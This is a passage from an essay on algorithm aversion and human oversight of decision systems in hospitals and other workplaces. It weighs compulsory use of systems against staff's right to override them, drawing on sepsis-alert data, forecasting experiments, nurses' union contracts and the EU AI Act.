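Distrust alone doesn't cause accidents or weaken oversight. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to fatigue and the burden on their work as much as to the model's failures. Staff who kept examining patients themselves protected the many people with sepsis whom the model missed. But if they ignored the other 87 per cent of alerts without looking, they also ignored most of the correct ones.

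### What is documented and what is inferred

| Route to harm | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored alerts | Sepsis patients died more often when clinicians confirmed the alert late or not at all | That the slow response caused the extra deaths |
| Disabled warnings | The NTSB named the taped whistle and the suppressed altitude warning as contributing factors | That the people warned would have reacted in time |
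| False assurance | Staff in Essex muted alerts and falsified checks before a patient's death | That managers elsewhere have removed safeguards because of inflated usage figures |
| Corrupted records | Staff falsified observations, and TREWS learns from clinicians' behaviour | That meaningless responses have made a working model worse |
| Nominal oversight of AI | People overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects | That distrust leads many reviewers to stop reading |

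Hospitals could test the inference about ignored alerts fairly cheaply. A computer could choose at random whether someone telephones the nurse after a sepsis alert. The calls would make a quick response more likely, and because they were assigned at random, confusing symptoms or an overstretched ward could not explain a difference in deaths between patients whose nurses were called and the rest.

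## Forcing use, allowing refusal and earning trust

A hospital manager may want to make nurses obey sepsis alerts because patients can die when alerts are ignored, while a nurse who has walked to dozens of bedsides for false alarms may want the freedom to refuse. Both have serious arguments, which depend partly on facts that researchers have tested. Employers can also try to make people want to use a system, and experiments provide some evidence about what works.

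### The argument for compulsion

Some argue that an employer should take away staff's discretion to override a system if it makes better decisions than they do on average, their overrides make decisions worse on average, and nothing gentler than an order stops them.

The first premise is often true. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at making decisions that further a specified goal. But a hospital may have bought a bad one, such as Epic's first sepsis model. A defender of compulsion can reply that the hospital should test the product on its own patients and compel use only if it outperforms the staff. That is a good answer where the hospital can measure outcomes and everyone agrees on the goal, but it fails for the Virginia judges, who were deliberately lenient with young defendants.

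The second premise is true in some workplaces, such as the firms whose hiring managers overruled a job test, but not in others, such as the spare-parts chain where merchants corrected sales forecasts. Even where overrides do more harm than good, banning them all may not be the best response. Suppose a retailer's software makes 1,000 stocking recommendations, 900 of them right, and merchants override 150.

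| | New products | Established products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides that correct a wrong recommendation | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Overrides that spoil a right one | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Net effect on the number of right decisions | +30 | −60 | −30 |

With full discretion, 870 decisions are right, compared with 900 if the retailer bans overrides and 930 if it bans them only for established products. However, to learn where overrides help, the retailer has to allow them for a while and record what happens. A court can't easily do that because it never sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

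In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues tested what happens when people are forced to use a model's forecasts. They asked 818 people online to forecast school students' percentiles on a maths test. Half had to accept a statistical model's forecasts for ten students, and the rest could adjust them, either freely or by up to ten percentiles. Those who had to accept the forecasts were significantly more accurate than those who could adjust them freely, though their average bonus was only about a cent higher. They were also less satisfied.

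Everyone then chose a method for ten more students. Only 12 per cent of those who had been forced to use the model chose to use it alone, compared with 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust it. But more than 80 per cent of every group still used the model in some way, so compulsion seems to have done more to make people want a say than to turn them against the model. Part of the difference between the groups may be because those forced to use the model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, and so had not seen their own errors.

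Compliance in this experiment was perfect because the software submitted the model's forecasts automatically. Employers who mandate a system usually keep a person in the process and order her to agree with it. She can respond by doing the minimum that the records require, as MedTech's staff did with their query target. An employer that wants the system's average accuracy would have to remove her from the decision. If it keeps her there with no power to disagree, it pays for human judgement without getting any, and she is the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong.

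### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over them, and this protects the technology. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

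One argument for a right to refuse is that it is unfair to hold someone responsible for an outcome she couldn't change. Hospitals and licensing boards hold nurses responsible for the care they give, so a nurse must be able to reject an alert that she thinks is wrong.

A hospital could also avoid the unfairness by promising that no nurse who follows an alert will have to answer for the result. But the promise would not bind a licensing board or a patient's lawyer. It would do nothing for the patient, and it would give nurses a strong reason to follow alerts they know are false.

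Oversight is a separate reason to let staff refuse, and it doesn't depend on blame. If a hospital cites human review as its protection against the system's errors, the reviewer must be able to stop them. A planner who must approve every discharge letter an AI drafts doesn't make the letters any safer, however carefully she reads them.

Formal permission to say no may not be enough either. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a composite of real nurses. An AI scheduling system gives her a shift she asked not to work, and in a week she can't find anyone on staff who can override it. Her hospital might well have a policy that humans make the final decision. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey of 2,300 members, reported in Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, 29 per cent said they couldn't override AI with their own clinical judgement.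 The union campaigns on the issue, so its members may not be typical.

### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company that develops a system classed as high-risk to design it so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it in a particular situation, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

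Neither article forbids employers from disciplining staff for overriding a system. A hospital could install software with a prominent override button, train its nurses to use it and still mark them down in appraisals each time they do. Regulators and courts might decide that these nurses lack the authority that Article 26 requires, but they have not had to rule on this because the duties don't apply yet.

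The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and law enforcement. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). These products include medical devices, so a sepsis alert that counts as one would have until then. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

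### What nurses have bargained for

American nurses have sought similar rights through union contracts. National Nurses United made the broadest demand in April 2024, calling for clinicians to be able to override AI where clinically appropriate "without the threat of discipline or discharge".

A contract at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals seems to come close to this. About 4,200 nurses reached a tentative agreement in February 2026 after a strike of nearly six weeks. In *Victory*, their union, NYSNA, lists safeguards against AI among its gains. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, reports that a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use her own clinical judgement, but that the agreement doesn't stop AI from eliminating nurses' jobs.

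Other contracts give nurses influence before a system reaches the ward. In 2025, nurses at South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI before it is introduced, which Kane, their union's executive director, describes as a first for nurses in New York State. A University of California contract from November 2025 guarantees nurses a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology, according to National Nurses United. It covers UC Davis Medical Center, where Melissa Beebe drew blood because of an alert she didn't believe. The most powerful term may be in a 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina, which, by the union's account, bars the hospital from using AI without union approval.

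Such clauses continued to spread in 2026. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won them for the first time. Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026) reports that nurses in Traverse City, Michigan, reached a tentative agreement with AI terms before their hospital had bought any note-taking or diagnostic AI for nursing. That was probably a good time to bargain, since the hospital had no purchase to defend.

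Kaiser Permanente made a milder commitment to the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its workers. The two parties' *AI and Technology* (2025) requires AI to complement clinical judgement "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". It doesn't say who decides what is appropriate, and it doesn't protect a nurse from discipline if she intervenes.

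Some employers reject even this much. Harvard turned down language on AI proposed by one of its unions. Its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows the university to use AI "in its sole discretion", though the union may raise concerns for discussion.

### When refusal protects the staff

The main objection to a right of refusal is that staff may use it to protect their habits or jobs, even when this harms patients or the public. When a hiring manager overrules a good test because she trusts her instincts, her firm loses money, but a nurse who dismisses a good alert for the same reason could cause a patient's death.

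Fear for jobs makes refusals harder to interpret. In July 2026, Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, laid off 12 nurses. Their union said AI would replace them, while the hospital described the technology as a nonclinical program for paperwork (Bronx Times, *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*). *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that one "virtual nurse" costs $9 an hour to run, compared with roughly $40 for a registered nurse. National Nurses United wants hospitals to employ more nurses instead, and cites research linking higher staffing to lower mortality. If that research is right, employing more nurses would benefit both patients and the union's members, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an objection to a particular system is meant to protect patients or members.

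A nurse who complains that seven in eight of a system's alerts are false may be right even if she has something to gain from complaining. The best response is to check her claim against what happened to the patients. It also helps to bargain over jobs and clinical judgement separately, because a nurse whose job is already secure has less reason to exaggerate a system's faults.

A limited right to refuse would meet much of the objection. A nurse would have to look at the patient after each alert, but could then reject it. Colleagues would later review a sample of her decisions, which would have to include alerts she followed as well as those she rejected. If the hospital investigates only overrides that end badly, nurses will learn that following alerts is safer for them, and they will rarely use the right to refuse.

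### A little control over the output

Letting people change an algorithm's output is the best-tested way to make them more willing to use it. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues told 288 people that a model's forecasts of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones. Others could adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles, or overrule any ten of its 20 forecasts. A second study, with 816 people, tested smaller adjustments.

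In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and time of day. They also showed some participants charts of how the model used each piece of information.

| Experiment | What changed | Share who chose the model, without and with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, study 1 | Could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles | 32% → 76% |
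| Dietvorst and colleagues, study 1 | Could overrule 10 of 20 forecasts | 32% → 73% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, study 2 | Could adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles | 47% → 68% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Could adjust forecasts by up to 50 bicycles | 51% → 74% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Saw how the model worked | 60% → 64% (not statistically significant) |

The effect of adjustability is large, and a separate team has replicated it with a different task. People also made more accurate forecasts when they could adjust the model, because more of them used it. They needed little control. Participants with two percentiles of leeway used only 1.3 of them on average, yet they chose the model about as often as those with ten. In a further experiment, leeway made people more willing to use another person's forecasts by about the same amount, so the effect isn't specific to algorithms.

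But such a small adjustment is nearly useless for correcting a serious error. If a formula gives the professor an 80 per cent chance of going to the cinema, a user who knows he has broken his leg can lower the forecast only to 78 per cent when the limit is two points. An employer who gave nurses this little control would get their cooperation but not the benefit of their knowledge. The option to overrule ten of 20 forecasts was about as popular, and it would let a nurse reject an alert completely when she had good reason to.

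How much leeway to allow depends on whether people have information that the system lacks. In Dietvorst's second round, participants who chose limited adjustments had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who chose free adjustments. But the model used the same information as the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, and that they didn't test professional forecasters.

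The bicycle study gives some support to both sides. People who could adjust the model's predictions freely had an average error of 100 rentals, compared with about 80 for the model, so most would have done better to use its predictions unchanged. Yet 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions. A ban on adjustments would have reduced the average error but prevented nearly all of these 68 people from beating the model.

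### Explanations and feedback

Employers often respond to distrust by explaining how a system works. In the bicycle study, the charts had no clear effect on whether people chose the model. People who saw them made slightly smaller errors, 109 rentals compared with 116, but that could be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect so small an effect reliably, so the study doesn't show that transparency is useless. The charts also described the model in general, and participants saw them before they knew they would have to choose whether to use it. A nurse might find it more useful to be told why a particular patient set off an alert.

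An explanation can also make people worse at catching errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Feedback on people's own accuracy addresses overconfidence instead. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their ability relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed them their mistakes helped them judge themselves better and rely on the AI more appropriately. But it could make reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves, perhaps because it made them doubt themselves more. A hospital that sends every nurse the same reminder that people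 make mistakes might therefore correct the overconfident nurses but make the less confident ones defer to the AI too much.

Comparing a nurse with the system would be harder than comparing a participant with a model. The hospital can look up what happened to patients whose alerts she dismissed, but she may have treated some of them anyway, and one nurse sees few true alerts in a month. Results pooled across a ward would be more reliable, though an overconfident nurse could blame the errors on her colleagues.

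### Involvement before the purchase

Sepsis Watch, which Duke University introduced in its emergency department in 2018, is a well-known example of involving clinicians in design. A model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the results and phones the doctor treating any patient at high risk. The doctor decides whether to start treatment. Clinicians helped define the problem and design this procedure.

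Sendak, Elish and colleagues, in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (2020), attribute the programme's acceptance to relationships with staff, respect for professional discretion and continuing feedback, even though the model's predictions couldn't be explained. Some of them had built the system, so they weren't neutral judges. Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* (2020) adds that the nurses did a great deal of extra work to make the system function, such as learning when to call a busy doctor and how to word the news. Duke didn't test a version designed without clinicians, so nobody can say how much their involvement contributed. A colleague's phone call is also harder to dismiss than an on-screen alert, regardless of who designed the system.

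Kaiser's agreement with the Alliance could eventually provide evidence on a much larger scale. A task force of five union and five management members will discuss national AI projects and make recommendations, and more than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers will suggest uses for AI. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the negotiations and report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* that the sharpest disagreement was over what early involvement meant. Union representatives wanted to take part from the moment someone defined the problem AI was meant to solve. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because of confidentiality and because Kaiser makes technology decisions in many places. Kochan had presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides before they negotiated, so he was also partly an adviser. Most of the agreement's effects were still to come when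 the study appeared.

The disagreement about timing matters because staff can change little once a contract is signed. They may be able to change the colour of an alert, for example, but not decide whether the hospital needs one. Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University, told Interlochen Public Radio that managers often choose a technology and then hand it "from top to bottom" to nurses who had no part in designing it.

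A test with a pass mark can protect staff who had no say in choosing a system. In its audit of the Army's headset, the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that officials define minimum levels of user acceptance before testing and check that the product had met them before production. The invented hospital could similarly run its alert silently on 1,000 patients, with nobody acting on the results, and buy it only if at least 20 per cent of the alerts proved right. The original version produces 114 alerts, of which about 16 are correct. It would need 23 correct alerts to pass, and would get them by luck about one time in 20. The improved version, which produces about 55 alerts with the same 16 correct, would need only 11 and would pass about 19 times in 20.

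Accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee acceptance, so the hospital would also need a short live trial with a second threshold, such as the share of nurses who want to keep the alert. Nurses and managers should agree on both thresholds before they see any results, since either side could otherwise choose one that gives the answer it wants. There seems to be no controlled trial of whether such thresholds lead to better reliance later, so the case for them rests on avoiding the cost of equipment that people refuse to use.

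Everyday management may also matter. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analyses surveys of more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Where the strategy was unclear, frequent users reported more burnout, but a clear strategy offset most of this among people who changed jobs. These are associations, and people who use AI every day may pay more attention to announcements about it. Employees also seemed to judge a strategy's clarity largely from their managers' feedback, so a memo from headquarters may do little by itself.

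### Why more use can be worse

Most of these studies measure whether people chose or used a system, which is not the same as whether their reliance on it was calibrated. In the forecasting experiments, more use led to better results because the researchers had supplied a model that beat most people. The same techniques would presumably also persuade people to use a worse model.

Suppose the invented hospital redesigns its alert, consults the nurses and gives them an override button they like, and the number of alerts they act on rises from 16 to 70.

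| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts acted on, out of 16 | 6.4 (40%) | 11.2 (70%) |
| False alerts acted on, out of 98 | 9.8 (10%) | 58.8 (60%) |
| All alerts acted on, out of 114 | 16.2 (14%) | 70.0 (61%) |

A dashboard would show that use had more than quadrupled. Nurses now reach about five more deteriorating patients, but they also make 49 more needless responses, about ten for each extra patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends, as before, on what a response involves. Before the redesign, nurses were four times as likely to act on a correct alert as on a false one, but now they are only slightly more likely to.

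To see this, the hospital needs to record outcomes for the alerts that nurses reject as well as the ones they follow. For some decisions, it could ask people to record their own judgement before they see the system's. Comparing their first and final judgements would show whether they mostly switched when the system was right. This takes extra time, so a hospital might do it one week in ten rather than for every patient.

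### A jet about to hit the ground

The argument for requiring people to use a system is strongest when the system has a good record and acts faster than a person can, as the Air Force's automatic collision-avoidance system does. Asking for the pilot's approval before each recovery would defeat that system's purpose.

Pilots still had some control, because their reactions in flight tests determined when the system would intervene. This is probably the most useful kind of control over a very fast machine, since people can exercise it calmly and in advance. The Air Force could reasonably order pilots to leave the system on during ordinary training flights, where it barely burdens them. In exchange, the Air Force should not blame a pilot for a manoeuvre that the software initiated.

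But speed alone doesn't justify preventing pilots from turning a system off. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor, and 346 people died. That software also acted quickly and was meant to make flying safer. Pilots need to know before takeoff that such a system exists, and they need some way to stop it if it fails.

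### A family under investigation

The argument for compulsion applies poorly to a child-welfare risk score. Call workers in Allegheny County have time to check a score, and their freedom to disagree limited the damage when some scores were wrong. The selective labels problem makes it hard for the county to measure the score's accuracy. People also disagree about the goal, because a needless investigation can frighten a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger.

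Complete discretion would be risky too. A worker might screen out a family because the caller annoyed her, or treat black and white families differently, as judges in Kentucky did when they overrode their own tool. The county requires a supervisor's approval to close a case with a very high score, which is a sensible compromise as long as supervisors don't refuse automatically. A worker could also write down her own view before she sees the score, because seeing the score first may lead her to adjust her view to fit. If the two disagree, her supervisor could compare them.

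A family has no contract with the county and no union to bargain over the score. If a call worker can't override the score, the parents' explanations can't affect her decision. Her discretion is therefore partly for their benefit, and she can't give it up just because a manager promises that nobody will blame her.
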